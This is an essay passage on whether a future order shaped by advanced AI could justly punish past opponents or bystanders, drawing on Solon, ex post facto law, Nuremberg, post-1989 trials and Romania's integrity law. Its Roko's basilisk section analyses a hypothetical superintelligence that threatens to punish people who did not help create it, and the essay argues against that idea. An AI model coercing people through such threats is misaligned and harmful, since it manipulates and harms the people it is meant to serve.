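A much older law seems to have punished neutrality itself. According to Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution*, Solon, who reformed the Athenian constitution in 594 BCE, saw that Athens was often in internal conflict while many citizens "from sheer indifference accepted whatever might turn up". He therefore made a law that anyone who did not take up arms with either side in a civil conflict would lose his rights as a citizen. This account dates from more than two centuries after Solon's reforms and may have been written by a pupil of Aristotle.

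A man who fought for the losing side had obeyed this law. The law would therefore have given a new order no ground for punishing people for not backing the winner, and it would have protected opponents better than bystanders.

The nineteenth-century historian George Grote thought Solon's law against neutrality would deter coups. A plotter usually counts on most people staying at home. If everyone had to choose a side, all those who disliked him would unite against him, and he could win only with majority support. Teegarden, in *The Inauthenticity of Solon's Law Against Neutrality*, thinks the law was meant to bring stability, since the winning side would probably have most citizens behind it. Schwuchow and Tridimas, in *The political economy of Solon's law against neutrality in civil wars*, find the law puzzling because it seems to encourage strife. They model the conflict as a contest for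 spoils among three groups, including the old aristocracy and a newer commercial elite.

Solon may never have passed a law against staying neutral in a civil war. Philon argued in 403 BCE that if staying away had been a crime, there would have been a law against it. In Lysias's speech, the accuser accepts that no such law existed and replies that no lawgiver could have imagined so grave an offence. That would be a strange reply if Solon, Athens's most famous lawgiver, had passed one. Scholars who believe in the law answer that the amnesty after the civil war made it improper to accuse Philon of an earlier crime, and that citing the law would have annoyed any councillor who had stayed neutral himself.

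Teegarden accepts answers like these but still rejects the idea that Solon made the law, because it would have allowed citizens to overthrow his constitution and perhaps helped them do it. Yet Solon publicly opposed Peisistratus, a popular tyrant, and is said to have made the Athenians swear to keep his laws. He also let a council of former magistrates try people who conspired against the state. If he had wanted to protect his constitution, he would surely have told citizens to defend it.

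A different translation may resolve the difficulty with Solon's law on stasis, or civil strife. Valdés Guía (2021), in *A New Reading of Solon's Law on Stasis*, thinks the law is genuine. On this reading, it required citizens to put their arms at the service of the whole people without joining either faction, and penalised those who did not. P.E. Van 't Wout, another classicist, reads it as a penalty for those who were not openly neutral. Because experts disagree about whether the law existed and, if it did, whether it banned neutrality or demanded it, the law is too uncertain to serve as a precedent.

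### Roko's basilisk

The best-known argument for punishing people who did not help comes from a July 2010 post by a user called Roko on Less Wrong, a forum founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that would have liked to exist sooner, because it could then have done more good. Such an AI might have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about the risks to human survival and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it would supposedly put people in danger.

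Roko was not recommending the punishment. The post called it unjust, and concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI gains if people help to bring it about.
2. People who expect punishment for not helping will help more.
3. The AI will carry out the punishment once it exists.
4. People can predict this, before the AI exists, well enough for it to change what they do.
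5. So anyone who understands the argument should help now or expect to suffer.

Premise 1 is plausible for almost any AI that has goals. Premise 2 is much less plausible, because people who thought a project would end with an AI torturing those who had not helped would have an excellent reason to sabotage it. Roko himself responded by arguing against building such an AI.

Most of the debate has been about whether the AI would really carry out the threat. Suppose one person's help is worth 10 units to the AI, and punishing one person costs it 1 unit. Once the AI exists, its payoffs are these:

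| | AI carries out the threat | AI does not bother |
|---|---|---|
| Person helped | 10 (nobody to punish) | 10 |
| Person did not help | −1 | 0 |

The person has already chosen, so the AI can't move from one row to the other. Punishing someone who didn't help lowers the AI's payoff by one unit and recovers none of the missing help, so anyone who can foresee this has no reason to fear punishment. The calculation would change if the AI expected to need help again, because punishing one person might frighten others into helping. That would be ordinary deterrence, which doesn't require any exotic reasoning about the past.

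### Why some decision theories seem to escape

That table relies on causal decision theory, the standard view among academic decision theorists, which ranks acts by what they cause. Some rival theories give a different answer, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both betray, they get $1 each. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more money by betraying, whatever the other does.

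Now suppose a player faces an exact copy of herself. The copy will make the same choice she does, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each. Causal decision theory still recommends betrayal, because her choice does not cause the copy's choice. Yudkowsky devised an alternative, timeless decision theory, which recommends cooperation if both players follow it and know this about each other. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, then developed updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the best overall policy rather than the best act in its current situation.

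The same reasoning applies to the AI. If people in the past could predict its policy perfectly and would respond to it, they would help if the policy was to punish, an outcome worth 10, and not help if the policy was mercy, an outcome worth 0. The AI would then compare 10 in the top left of the table with 0 in the bottom right, instead of −1 with 0 in the bottom row, and would choose to be the kind of AI that punishes.

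Prediction would not have to be perfect. Suppose a share *q* of the people who would not help a merciful AI would help an AI whose real policy was to punish. The policy gains 10 units from each of those people and loses 1 unit for each of the others. It produces a net gain if 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or if *q* is above 1/11 (about 9%).

That bar is harder to meet than it may sound, because *q* counts only people who respond to the AI's actual policy. Someone frightened into helping by the mere idea of punishment would help whether or not the AI meant to carry it out, so punishing others gains the AI nothing from that person. Yudkowsky made essentially this point in 2014, when he wrote that a blackmailing AI would most like people to believe its threat without having to act on it. To rule that out, people would need to know in great detail how the AI reasons. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody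 on Earth knew this, himself included, even if they were trying to set themselves up as victims. Nobody can inspect the code of a machine that doesn't exist, so *q* is probably close to zero.

One can also imagine an AI that punishes people for rushing its creation, and it's hard to see why anyone should fear it more or less than one that punishes people for not helping.

Yudkowsky also argues, as quoted in the article *Roko's basilisk*, that decision theories like his own tell rational agents to ignore blackmail. If people never give in, the AI loses 1 unit for each person it punishes and gains nothing, so it has no reason to adopt a policy of punishment. He has illustrated the idea with a game in which two people split $10 or, if they can't agree, get nothing. If one demands $6, the other should accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The demand then earns a little under $5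 on average, which is less than the player would have got by asking for half.

I find no proof behind this second reply that matches its confidence.

 

Nobody has proved that updateless decision theory resists all blackmail, and the theory does not yet have a complete formal statement. Real people also often give in to threats. Roko reported that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute had terrible nightmares about the idea.

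Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping at about zero, and said that if he expected a design to do so, he would build a different one. Most Less Wrong users also rejected the argument. But Yudkowsky had deleted the post that made the argument and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous and persuaded many outsiders that the forum believed it. *Roko's basilisk* reports that he later called the deletion "a huge mistake".

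People's lack of knowledge protects them only from threats by an AI that nobody has built. Human builders can state their threats openly. A company that expected to dominate the economy could publicly announce that people who had not supported it would get worse medical care, which would make Premise 4 true. The company would still gain nothing by carrying out the threat afterwards, unless it had committed itself in advance or wanted to frighten someone else. The announcement would also probably turn many people against the company.

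Roko's judgment that the punishment would be unjust does not depend on any decision theory. The victims would have known about AI, so they could not plead ignorance. But a duty to give all one's disposable income goes far beyond anything French rescue law requires, and a woman who gave half of hers would be punished while a neighbour who had never read about AI would not. People would therefore learn to avoid the subject. Builders who want more help can offer to pay for it instead of threatening punishment.

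## Punishing acts that were lawful when they were done

Most opponents of AI in 2026 broke no law, and neither did the bystanders. To punish them, a new order would have to invent an offence and apply it to past conduct. Lawyers call such a law *ex post facto*. Constitutions and human rights treaties forbid these laws but allow some exceptions, which a victor sure of having been right would probably try to use.

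### What the rule forbids

The classic definition comes from a quarrel over a will. In 1795 Connecticut's legislature ordered a new hearing in an inheritance case. A couple named Calder lost the property as a result, and argued that the legislature had passed an ex post facto law, which the American constitution forbids. They lost again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Calder v. Bull* (1798). Justice Samuel Chase explained that the ban covers only criminal laws, of four kinds:

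| Kind of law | An invented example |
|---|---|
| Makes an innocent act criminal after the event, and punishes it | A 2035 law that jails people who signed a petition against AI in 2026 |
| Makes a crime more serious than it was | Past trespass at a data center becomes terrorism |
| Increases the punishment | The maximum sentence for leaking a model's weights rises from five years to thirty, for old leaks too |
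| Loosens the rules of evidence in order to convict | Courts may convict past saboteurs on an AI system's estimate that they are probably guilty |

Retrospective laws that help the accused are allowed, and Chase had no objection to pardons. He thought retrospective laws about property were generally unjust, but that the ex post facto clause did not forbid them. The clause still leaves room for such laws, and the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 70* gives the example of New York, which revived civil claims over child abuse after the time limit for suing had passed. A new order under American rules could not jail a campaigner for having delayed AI, but it might try to make her pay damages, and she would have to rely on another part of the constitution for protection.

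The UN General Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1966. Article 15 forbids a state to convict anyone of an act that was not an offence "under national or international law, at the time when it was committed", or to impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. If the law later becomes more lenient, the offender benefits.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains the same two prohibitions. As an exception, both treaties allow states to try a person for an act that was criminal, when it was done, under the general principles of law recognised by "civilised nations" (in the Convention) or "the community of nations" (in the Covenant). The European Court of Human Rights has read the Convention's exception narrowly, as a clause meant to remove any doubt about the trials that followed the Second World War. Governments may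 not suspend Article 7 even in wartime, according to the court's *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024).

Article 7 also forbids courts to stretch an old offence to cover new conduct. This may matter more than the ban on retroactive statutes, because a government can often use laws it already has. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkish courts convicted thousands of alleged followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights objected that the Turkish courts had treated the use of a messaging app as almost automatic proof of membership. On May 5, 2026 it found another violation of Article 7, by 11 votes to six, in the case of Şaban Yasak, whom a Turkish court had convicted in 2018. The ECBA's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), by an association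 of European defence lawyers that took part in the case, notes that this reversed a 2024 judgment by a smaller panel. So even experienced judges disagree about when interpretation becomes retroactive punishment. A new order could similarly apply an ordinary sabotage law to everyone who had given $20 to a protest group if one of its members later burned down a substation.

### Whether the reasons survive a very strong ruler

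The first reason for the rule is fair warning. People can avoid punishment only if they can find out beforehand which acts will lead to it. This reason applies however strong the ruler is. If anything, it is stronger for an order created by AI, because that order does not exist in 2026 and nobody can look up its laws. Nobody knows whether it will be a government, a company or a machine.

The second reason is that law is meant to guide what people do, and a command to have acted differently last year can't guide anyone. People would need this guidance to plan their lives even if a very strong ruler could prevent most crimes without it, by watching everybody and stepping in. They couldn't plan if anything they did today might be an offence tomorrow.

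If people expect the eventual winner to punish past opposition, that expectation does guide their conduct, much as Roko's imagined AI was supposed to frighten people into helping it. But it leads them to guess who will win and obey that party instead of the law. When there are several possible winners, their demands conflict. An engineer in 2026 who tried to stay safe from a future American government, a future Chinese one and a dominant firm would have to help each of them while also opposing it to satisfy the other two.

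The third reason is to restrain rulers. Chase thought the American ban probably came from experience with the British parliament, which had passed acts condemning named people to death or banishment. Parliament always claimed that the kingdom's safety depended on it. Chase mocked the idea that a traitor, once discovered, could be so formidable, "or the government so insecure", and blamed most such laws on ambition, resentment and "vindictive malice".

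A ruler that can overpower everyone else has an even weaker excuse for retroactive punishment than those parliaments had. Its safety can hardly depend on jailing a retired teacher for a petition. Unfortunately, the same strength means that no court can make it obey the rule. Advanced AI might also make individuals more dangerous. If a single person could use it to design a pathogen, even a very strong government could have reason to fear a few opponents. That is a good reason to ban such work from now on and to watch the people who might do it, but punishing them for what they lawfully did ten years earlier would probably add little.

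### Nuremberg and the case for exceptions

Some acts are so terrible that leaving them unpunished merely because a dictator's laws allowed them seems worse than breaking the rule against retroactive punishment. The best-known test of that rule came in 1945, when the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union put the surviving German leaders on trial at Nuremberg. The charges were conspiracy, crimes against peace (waging a war of aggression), war crimes, and crimes against humanity.

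The charge of war crimes at Nuremberg raised little difficulty, because armies had long tried soldiers for murdering prisoners. But on the day before the trial opened, the defence lawyers jointly objected to the charge of aggression. They argued that when Germany attacked Poland in 1939, no law made aggression a crime for individuals, and no statute had set a penalty for it or created a court to try it.

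The judges gave two answers. The first was that the attacks were illegal because Germany had joined the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy. The second was that the rule against retroactive punishment is a principle of justice, and does not protect someone who attacks his neighbours in breach of his own treaties, because he "must know that he is doing wrong". The first answer is incomplete, because the pact bound states and did not mention individuals or punishment. The tribunal replied that the Hague rules on warfare did not mention punishment either, but courts had for years enforced them against individuals.

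Crimes against humanity were also largely new as a legal category, though murder and enslavement were already crimes. The judges limited the charge to acts connected with the war, which left out most of the persecution inside Germany before 1939. They sentenced 12 men to death, all of whom they had convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity. They sentenced nobody to death for aggression alone, which was legally the weakest charge. Rudolf Hess, whom they convicted only of conspiracy and aggression, got life imprisonment.

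The critics' best argument was about who the judges were. The Soviet Union had invaded Poland and Finland in 1939 and was now judging others for aggression. Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge at the parallel trial in Tokyo, would have acquitted all the Japanese defendants, partly because he did not think aggressive war had been a crime. If "he must have known it was wrong" is enough to convict someone, and the winner decides what the loser must have known, almost any defeated party is at risk. An AI builder who thinks that [delay kills](#) might say that everyone who campaigned for delay must have known it was wrong.

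### Radbruch, Hart and Fuller

Gustav Radbruch, a German law professor and former justice minister whom the Nazis had dismissed, proposed a narrower exception in 1946, now known as Radbruch's formula. He argued that judges should normally apply even an unjust statute, because people need to be able to rely on the law. But if the conflict between the statute and justice becomes intolerable, the statute must give way. And if the lawmakers did not aim at justice, and deliberately denied the equality at its core, what they made was never law.

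In a criminal trial, the formula removes a permission. Suppose a criminal code forbids killing, and a later decree allows guards to kill people of a certain religion. A judge who sets aside the decree can convict a guard under the older ban on killing. If no older law banned the act, setting aside the statute that allowed it leaves the prosecutor with no crime to charge.

The best-known debate about this kind of case was between the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and the American Lon Fuller, in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. In 1944 a German woman who wanted to get rid of her husband reported him for insulting Hitler while he was home on leave. A military court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his freedom. Hart, relying on a faulty published account, believed the court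 had declared the Nazi statute invalid because it was immoral.

Hart thought that an immoral law is still a law. In his view, the new German state therefore had to choose between two evils, letting the woman go or punishing her under an openly retroactive statute. His best argument is that breaking the rule against retroactive punishment sacrifices something valuable, and judges who declare that the old law was never law hide that sacrifice, perhaps even from themselves. They also acquire a method they can use again in less terrible cases.

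Fuller replied that Hart was giving too much credit to what the Nazis called law. The regime had used secret statutes, and in 1934 it passed a retroactive statute to legalise the murders of Hitler's rivals in that summer's purge. Its courts ignored the wording of statutes when the party wanted a conviction, and Fuller thought that, on a fair reading, the statutes in this case did not cover remarks made privately to a wife. People can rely on law only if the state publishes it and officials follow it. Where neither happened, a later court that refuses to honour the old rules takes away nothing people could have relied on.

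Hart and Fuller are famous as opponents, but both preferred a retroactive statute for punishing the informers, though Fuller wanted it as a symbol of a clean break with the past. Neither view would help a new order justify punishing most opponents of AI. Hart would insist that it admit to punishing people for lawful acts. Fuller's doubts apply where the old legal system had broken down, but someone who campaigned against AI in a democracy in 2026 could read the laws and expect officials to generally follow them.

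### Budapest and the Berlin Wall

After 1989, courts had to decide how to treat crimes that communist governments had allowed or ordered. In November 1991, Hungary's parliament passed a law allowing prosecution of treason, murder and fatal assault committed between December 1944 and May 1990, if political reasons had kept the state from prosecuting them. Many of the cases dated from the crushing of the 1956 uprising, and the time limit for prosecuting them had run out decades earlier. President Árpád Göncz sent the law to the Constitutional Court before signing it.

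The court struck it down in March 1992. The acts had been crimes when they were committed, so the law was not retroactive in the plainest sense. But the judges held that once a time limit expires, the offender gains a right not to be punished, and the state can't take that right away to make up for its own failure to prosecute. They also rejected the idea that the fall of communism had suspended the ordinary rules, because the new republic had come about lawfully and the old laws remained in force until changed. In their view, a state could not establish the rule of law by breaking it. The American Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2003, holding by five votes to four that California could not revive prosecutions for child abuse after the time limit had expired.

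German courts convicted the border guards who had shot people fleeing to the West and the leaders behind them. Egon Krenz, the last communist party leader, received six and a half years in prison. Heinz Kessler, a former defence minister, received seven and a half years, and his deputy Fritz Streletz received five and a half. All three argued in Strasbourg that East German law had permitted the shootings. The German courts had relied partly on Radbruch's formula to reject this defence.

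The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against the men in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), but on different grounds. It relied on East Germany's own laws. The constitution protected life and liberty, the border statute allowed gunfire only as a last resort against serious crimes, and the country had ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In practice, the leaders had ordered guards to stop escapes by any means. The court explains in its guide that a state practice does not count as "law" under Article 7 if it breaks the written law and leaves it without real effect. The men had helped create that practice, so they could hardly complain that it had misled them.

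This reasoning is much more convincing when applied to a party leader than to a conscript. In a companion case, the court upheld the conviction of a young guard who had shot an unarmed man swimming towards West Berlin in 1972. Three of the 17 judges dissented. The guard had not written any of the laws, his superiors rewarded such shootings, and nobody could have expected an East German prosecutor to charge him.

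The main difference between the rulings is that the Hungarian legislators tried to change the legal position after the event, while the Strasbourg judges held that the killings had been crimes under the law of the time. This does not explain everything, because Germany also had a problem with time limits. In 1993 its parliament declared that they had been suspended during communist rule for crimes that the regime refused to prosecute, which is close to what the Hungarian judges had forbidden. A defendant might see little difference between the two, although the Germans could say that they were recognising a suspension that had existed all along.

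A state cannot rely on the exception just by calling an act a crime under international law. Hungary later tried some of the 1956 killings as crimes against humanity, which have no time limit. In *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), the Strasbourg court found that convicting an army captain had breached Article 7, because the Hungarian courts had not properly shown that shooting an armed insurgent was a crime against humanity under the international law of 1956.

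These rulings put a new order's officials at some risk. In 2011 the Strasbourg court rejected a complaint from a former Czechoslovak prosecutor who took part in a 1950 show trial that sent opponents of communism to their deaths. The trial had flagrantly broken the country's own laws, so she could not use the death sentences as a defence. If a new order condemned its opponents in sham trials, it would create evidence against its prosecutors, though this would matter only if it lost power.

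### When losing a post is a punishment

A government that cannot legally jail its former opponents may still try to keep them out of jobs. The rule against punishing acts that were lawful when they were done applies only if this exclusion counts as punishment.

In 1865, at the end of the American Civil War, Missouri adopted a constitution that required clergy, lawyers, teachers and others to swear that they had never fought against the Union or shown sympathy for its enemies by word or act. John Cummings, a Catholic priest, preached without taking the oath. A court fined him $500 and ordered him jailed until he paid. In *Cummings v. Missouri* (1867), the Supreme Court ruled for Cummings by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that taking away a right someone has enjoyed, including the right to follow a profession, can be a punishment, depending on the reasons for it. Many of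 the acts listed in the oath had nothing to do with fitness to preach or teach, so the oath punished people for past acts, some of which had not been offences at the time.

On the same day, by the same majority, the court decided *Ex parte Garland*. Augustus Garland, an Arkansas lawyer, had sat in the Confederate congress. President Andrew Johnson had pardoned him, but an act of Congress required lawyers in the federal courts to swear that they had never supported the rebellion. The court let Garland practise again. The four dissenters thought that loyalty was a reasonable qualification for a lawyer, and that requiring it was no more a punishment than requiring an examination. Their argument is serious, since every qualification excludes somebody because of the past. In 1898 the court allowed New York to ban a doctor from practising because of an old conviction, treating the ban as a test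 of good character.

The Strasbourg court decides whether a measure is criminal by looking at how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe the penalty could be. The kind of offence counts most. According to the guide, job restrictions on former KGB agents in Lithuania were not criminal under this test, and neither was the impeachment of the country's president. An opponent of AI whom a new order shut out of a profession might therefore win under Field's reasoning but lose under Article 7. The severity of the penalty could help her, because a ban on using advanced AI would do more damage than a fine or a few months in prison if nearly all paid work required access to it.

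These rules bind only governments. A dominant company that refused to serve its former critics would not break any of them, at least until a court decided that the company was in effect a government.

### Romania's integrity law

Romania is now arguing over the same point. Dominic Fritz, a German who was elected mayor of Timișoara in 2020, leads the reformist Save Romania Union. In November 2020 he signed a report on a zoning change that benefited a man who had lent him 25,000 lei (about €5,000) for his campaign. Fritz says he was only continuing a procedure his predecessor had begun. The country's integrity agency found a conflict of interest in 2024, and the High Court made the finding final on June 18, 2026 (Dumitrescu, *Romania's High Court rules that Timișoara mayor Dominic Fritz...*, 2026).

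Parliament then passed a new integrity law with an amendment from the rival Social Democrats. Thirty days after the law takes effect, the amendment ends the mandate of anyone who already has a final finding of this kind, according to Pantea (2026), in *Lovitură pentru Dominic Fritz la CCR*. Romanians call it the "Fritz amendment", although more than 120 people could lose their posts, according to DCNews' *Peste 120 de persoane riscă să-și piardă funcțiile după decizia CCR* (2026).

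The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment on August 17. *Cum justifică CCR „Amendamentul Fritz” din noua lege a Integrității* (Voicu and Cozmei, 2026) reports that the judges agreed that the ban on retroactive laws has "absolute value", but held that a new law may apply to legal situations still under way, to protect the integrity of public office. Three judges dissented, mainly because they thought the amendment was retroactive, according to *Trei judecători ai Curții Constituționale s-au opus deciziei* (Hera, 2026). *Fritz, cu mandatul în joc după schimbarea regulilor din mers* (Pantea, 2026) covers criticism from Cristi Danileț, a former judge, who recalled earlier decisions in which the same court had refused to let new laws affect mandates that had already begun.

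Legal commentators disagree about how bad the ruling is. Cornea argues in *Romania's Retroactive Amendment Constitutionally Upheld* (2026) that the amendment violates both the ban on retroactivity and the electoral rights of EU citizens, and wants the EU to act urgently. Pîrvulescu, in *Nobody Called Karlsruhe Captured* (2026), calls the judgment "contested and badly reasoned" but rejects the charge that politicians have captured the court.

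The government's representative in the county ordered Fritz's removal on October 2, and a deputy has been running the city. By November 17, according to Dima (2026), in *Cazul Dominic Fritz ajunge la Curtea de Justiție a Uniunii Europene*, a court in Timișoara had put four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, asked for a fast-track answer and suspended its own proceedings. It wants to know:

1. whether EU law protects the mandate of an elected EU citizen, or only the right to stand
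2. whether a new law may add a consequence to a conflict of interest that courts have already settled under an older one
3. whether this is allowed if the new law no longer penalises the act in question
4. whether removal may be automatic, with no judge weighing how serious the act was

Romania has a better case than Missouri had under Field's test, because a conflict of interest bears directly on fitness to be mayor, while sympathy for the Confederacy had little to do with fitness to preach. Romania's case looks weakest on the third question. Fritz argues that the new law exempts local politicians who take part in adopting general regulations, and that the exemption covers what he did. If he is right, parliament decided that the conduct was acceptable in future mayors and still removed a sitting one for it, which is hard to explain as concern for integrity.

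### Three invented cases

No court has tried a case like the three that follow, so the answers are inferences from the rules and rulings above.

A campaigner organises a referendum for a two-year moratorium on training the most powerful AI models. Voters approve it and parliament passes it. AI turns out well, and the new order blames her for the deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. To convict her, it would need a law of the first kind on Chase's list. The exception for general principles of law works in her favour, because the Covenant protects the right to take part in public affairs. Radbruch's formula wouldn't help her accusers either, because even if a judge declared the moratorium so unjust that it had never been law, there would be no older offence to charge her with. (An official who had shot engineers to enforce it could be charged, because the ban on killing would apply.)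 The new order could decline to appoint her to its AI agency, but barring her from teaching would repeat what Missouri did to Father Cummings.

If an engineer at an AI company secretly corrupts a training run and destroys three months of work before the new order takes power, a court may try him afterwards, because damaging a computer system on purpose was already a crime. The court must apply the old law, and the sentence can't exceed the old maximum. It must also hear any defence he could have raised at the time, including necessity, even if it is unlikely to succeed. Prosecutors could use new AI tools to recover deleted logs, because better detective work doesn't change the legal standard of proof. They could not relabel the act as an attack on humanity's future and ask for life imprisonment. If the time limit had run out before anyone noticed the sabotage, the Hungarian ruling would also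 protect him from prosecution.

The executive is the hardest case. She runs a company whose own researchers put the chance that its next model will kill everyone at 10%. No law specifically forbids the training run, so she goes ahead, and no disaster follows. A prosecutor should first check whether the run was lawful. Some American states make it a crime to recklessly put others in danger of death. A court could try to apply such a law to her without inventing a new one, though it would have to ask whether she could have foreseen that reading. If the run was lawful on any honest reading, the rule protects her, even if what she did was [much worse](#) than anything the campaigner or the engineer did.

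Many people will find that result intolerable, and they can argue from Nuremberg that the executive knew the danger and must have known that it was wrong to impose it on eight billion people. But the German leaders had broken treaties their country had signed, and most had ordered killings that were crimes almost everywhere. The executive broke no public rule. If moral certainty could replace a rule, the campaigner would lose her protection too, because the builders might be just as certain that she had done wrong. A government can still make such gambles a crime from now on, and remove the next model from the executive's control while the danger lasts.

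## Who can be held to account, and how far

Some acts on both sides were already crimes, so a court may punish them, but it needs a reason to do so because punishment deliberately makes a person worse off. Accountability is broader than punishment. Sikkink and Kim (2009), in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions*, use a definition in which some people have a right to hold others to a standard, judge whether they met it, and penalise them if they did not. The penalty may be prison, damages, dismissal or a published finding of fault.

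### Four reasons to punish

Take the engineer who secretly corrupted a training run and destroyed three months of work. There are four common arguments for sending him to prison:

- Desert: he ought to suffer for what he did.
- Deterrence: other people will see what happened to him and think twice.
- Public condemnation: a sentence is a public statement that sabotage is wrong.
- Prevention of repetition: he can't do it again from a cell.

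A new order might be able to stop most crime before it happened. AI systems could check every change to a model's code, watch the approaches to every data center, and lock a suspect out of a network within seconds. An order with that much surveillance would need much less punishment to deter crime, though people might reasonably hate being watched so closely.

Suppose sabotage is worth 100 units to the saboteur if it works. If half of all attempts succeed and the police catch one saboteur in five, the penalty must exceed 250 units for him to expect a loss (0.5 × 100 ÷ 0.2). If only 1% of attempts succeed and the police catch 99% of saboteurs, a penalty of just over one unit is enough. Few criminals calculate like this, but studies of ordinary crime, as Sikkink and Kim summarise them, also find that a higher chance of punishment deters people. They do not find that harsher punishments such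 as the death penalty do. A saboteur ready to die for his cause would ignore the small penalty, but probably the large one too.

The argument does not cover the people who run the surveillance. If a few officials or executives control the systems that watch everyone else, nobody may be watching them, and fear of a later trial could be one of the few things that restrains them. Deterrence therefore remains a good reason to punish abuses by the new order's rulers, though they are also the people who would be hardest to bring before a court.

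Prison would also be less necessary to prevent a repeat offence, because the engineer can't sabotage the arrival of an order that is already in place. If he still seems dangerous, the new order can deny him access to the systems he might damage. This restriction might never end, even though it sounds milder than a fixed prison sentence, because it would rest on a prediction that he is dangerous. He would therefore need regular chances to show that the prediction was wrong.

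Public condemnation remains a stronger reason to punish, because preventing future sabotage does not acknowledge the people whom past sabotage hurt. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses disapproval. It is less clear that expressing disapproval requires hurting the offender. A court could publish a finding of guilt and send the engineer home. That might be enough for three months of lost work, but if he had killed someone, it would look like an insult to the victim's family. The value of the condemnation also depends on who makes it. People learn very little from a verdict if everybody knows that the winners would have condemned their opponents anyway.

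Retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not the suffering does any further good, is the only one of the four that the new order's power does not affect. *Does suffering suffice?* (Bauer and Poama, 2020) describes a thought experiment that the legal philosopher Michael Moore uses to defend it. Moore starts from a real rape and robbery, then supposes that the rapist has become harmless after an accident and has inherited enough money that he has no need to rob. The state could pretend to punish him and nobody would find out. Moore thinks most people would still want the punishment to be real, and that this is evidence that the rapist deserves it.

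In a world where AI could make almost any offender harmless, Moore's imaginary case would be ordinary. Martha Nussbaum disagrees with his conclusion. She calls the idea that suffering by itself brings about justice "magical thinking", because suffering does not undo the crime. Victor Tadros also disagrees, arguing that a person who sees that she has done wrong suffers because she did wrong, not because she thinks her suffering is valuable. Some retributivists claim only that nobody should suffer more than they deserve, which is a weaker claim than Moore's. Even on Moore's view, the new order could not punish peaceful opponents, because they did nothing to deserve it.

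### Claims against the builders

A new order that wanted accountability would have to hear complaints about its builders too. The main complaint does not depend on anything having gone wrong:

1. Builders exposed everyone alive to a serious risk of death.
2. Hardly any of those people agreed to this, and none could opt out.
3. Exposing people to a serious risk without their agreement wrongs them, even if no harm follows, unless there is an adequate justification.
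4. So builders who had no adequate justification wronged everyone alive.

Premise 3 is easy to accept in an extreme case. A man who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins it, points it at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger has wronged her, even if the gun doesn't fire and she never wakes. But every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk of death without asking them, and few people think that driving wrongs anyone. One difference is the size of the risk. Britain's safety regulator treats a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most an industry should impose on members of the public. A 10% chance of killing everyone is a thousand times that, and even a 1% chance is a hundred times.

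Driving also differs because drivers mostly expose one another to similar risks, as the legal scholar George Fletcher pointed out in 1972, so each accepts the danger in return for the same freedom. A rice farmer in Bihar does not expose an AI company to a comparable risk. If the new order is generous, he might share in its benefits, which would make the gamble less unfair, but nobody would have asked him beforehand.

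Premise 1 is more open to dispute. A builder who had good grounds for putting the risk at one in a million did not knowingly gamble with anyone's life. The complaint is strongest against people who themselves estimated the risk to be high and carried on. Against premise 2, builders can say that elected governments knew about the work and allowed it. This is a fair reply to those governments' own voters, who often have to accept risks that a majority has approved, but a poor one to the great majority of humanity, who live in other countries.

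The ban on retroactive punishment protects builders from prison if their work was lawful, but not from blame or from losing control of the next model. To answer the blame, they need the justification that premise 3 allows for. The one they give most often is that somebody worse would otherwise have built advanced AI first.

It can be a real defence for a company that built a dangerous AI that a rival would otherwise have built a more dangerous one. Suppose a reckless rival would have built an AI with a 12% chance of killing everyone, but a more careful company first builds one with a 10% chance. With eight billion people alive, the difference saves 160 million lives in expectation. On those figures, people should be grateful to the company, or at least glad that it existed. But if the rival was hurrying only because the company had entered the race, and would otherwise have taken three more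 years and reduced the risk to 5%, then the company has doubled the risk.

Every company in a race to build advanced AI can claim that its rivals are less careful, but at most one can be right. A tribunal could ask whether the company had evidence that a worse rival was close behind, whether it sought an agreement to slow down, and whether it used its lead to take more care or only to extend the lead. The tribunal should put equivalent questions to a saboteur who says he broke the law to prevent something worse.

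Holding builders to account also requires deciding who counts as one. Some critics of the AI companies want stigma, regulation and financial pressure to fall on the people responsible for developing AI that matches or surpasses humans, not on those merely associated with it. They would leave alone someone who works on self-driving cars or who mixes with AI developers to try to stop them. This seems right, since blaming the wrong people is unfair and gives those responsible no reason to change.

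The line is harder to draw inside a company. When the Nuremberg tribunal declared the Gestapo a criminal organisation, it excluded people who had done purely clerical, stenographic or janitorial work, and included the rest only if they had known of the crimes or taken part in them. The same method can be applied to AI companies, though they are not equivalent to the Gestapo. An executive who knew the risk estimate and approved the training run is responsible, while the office cleaner is not. A safety researcher falls somewhere in between, because she makes the model less dangerous but her presence may also reassure regulators who ought to be worried. Her responsibility depends more on what she knew and whether she could have stopped anything than on which company employed her.

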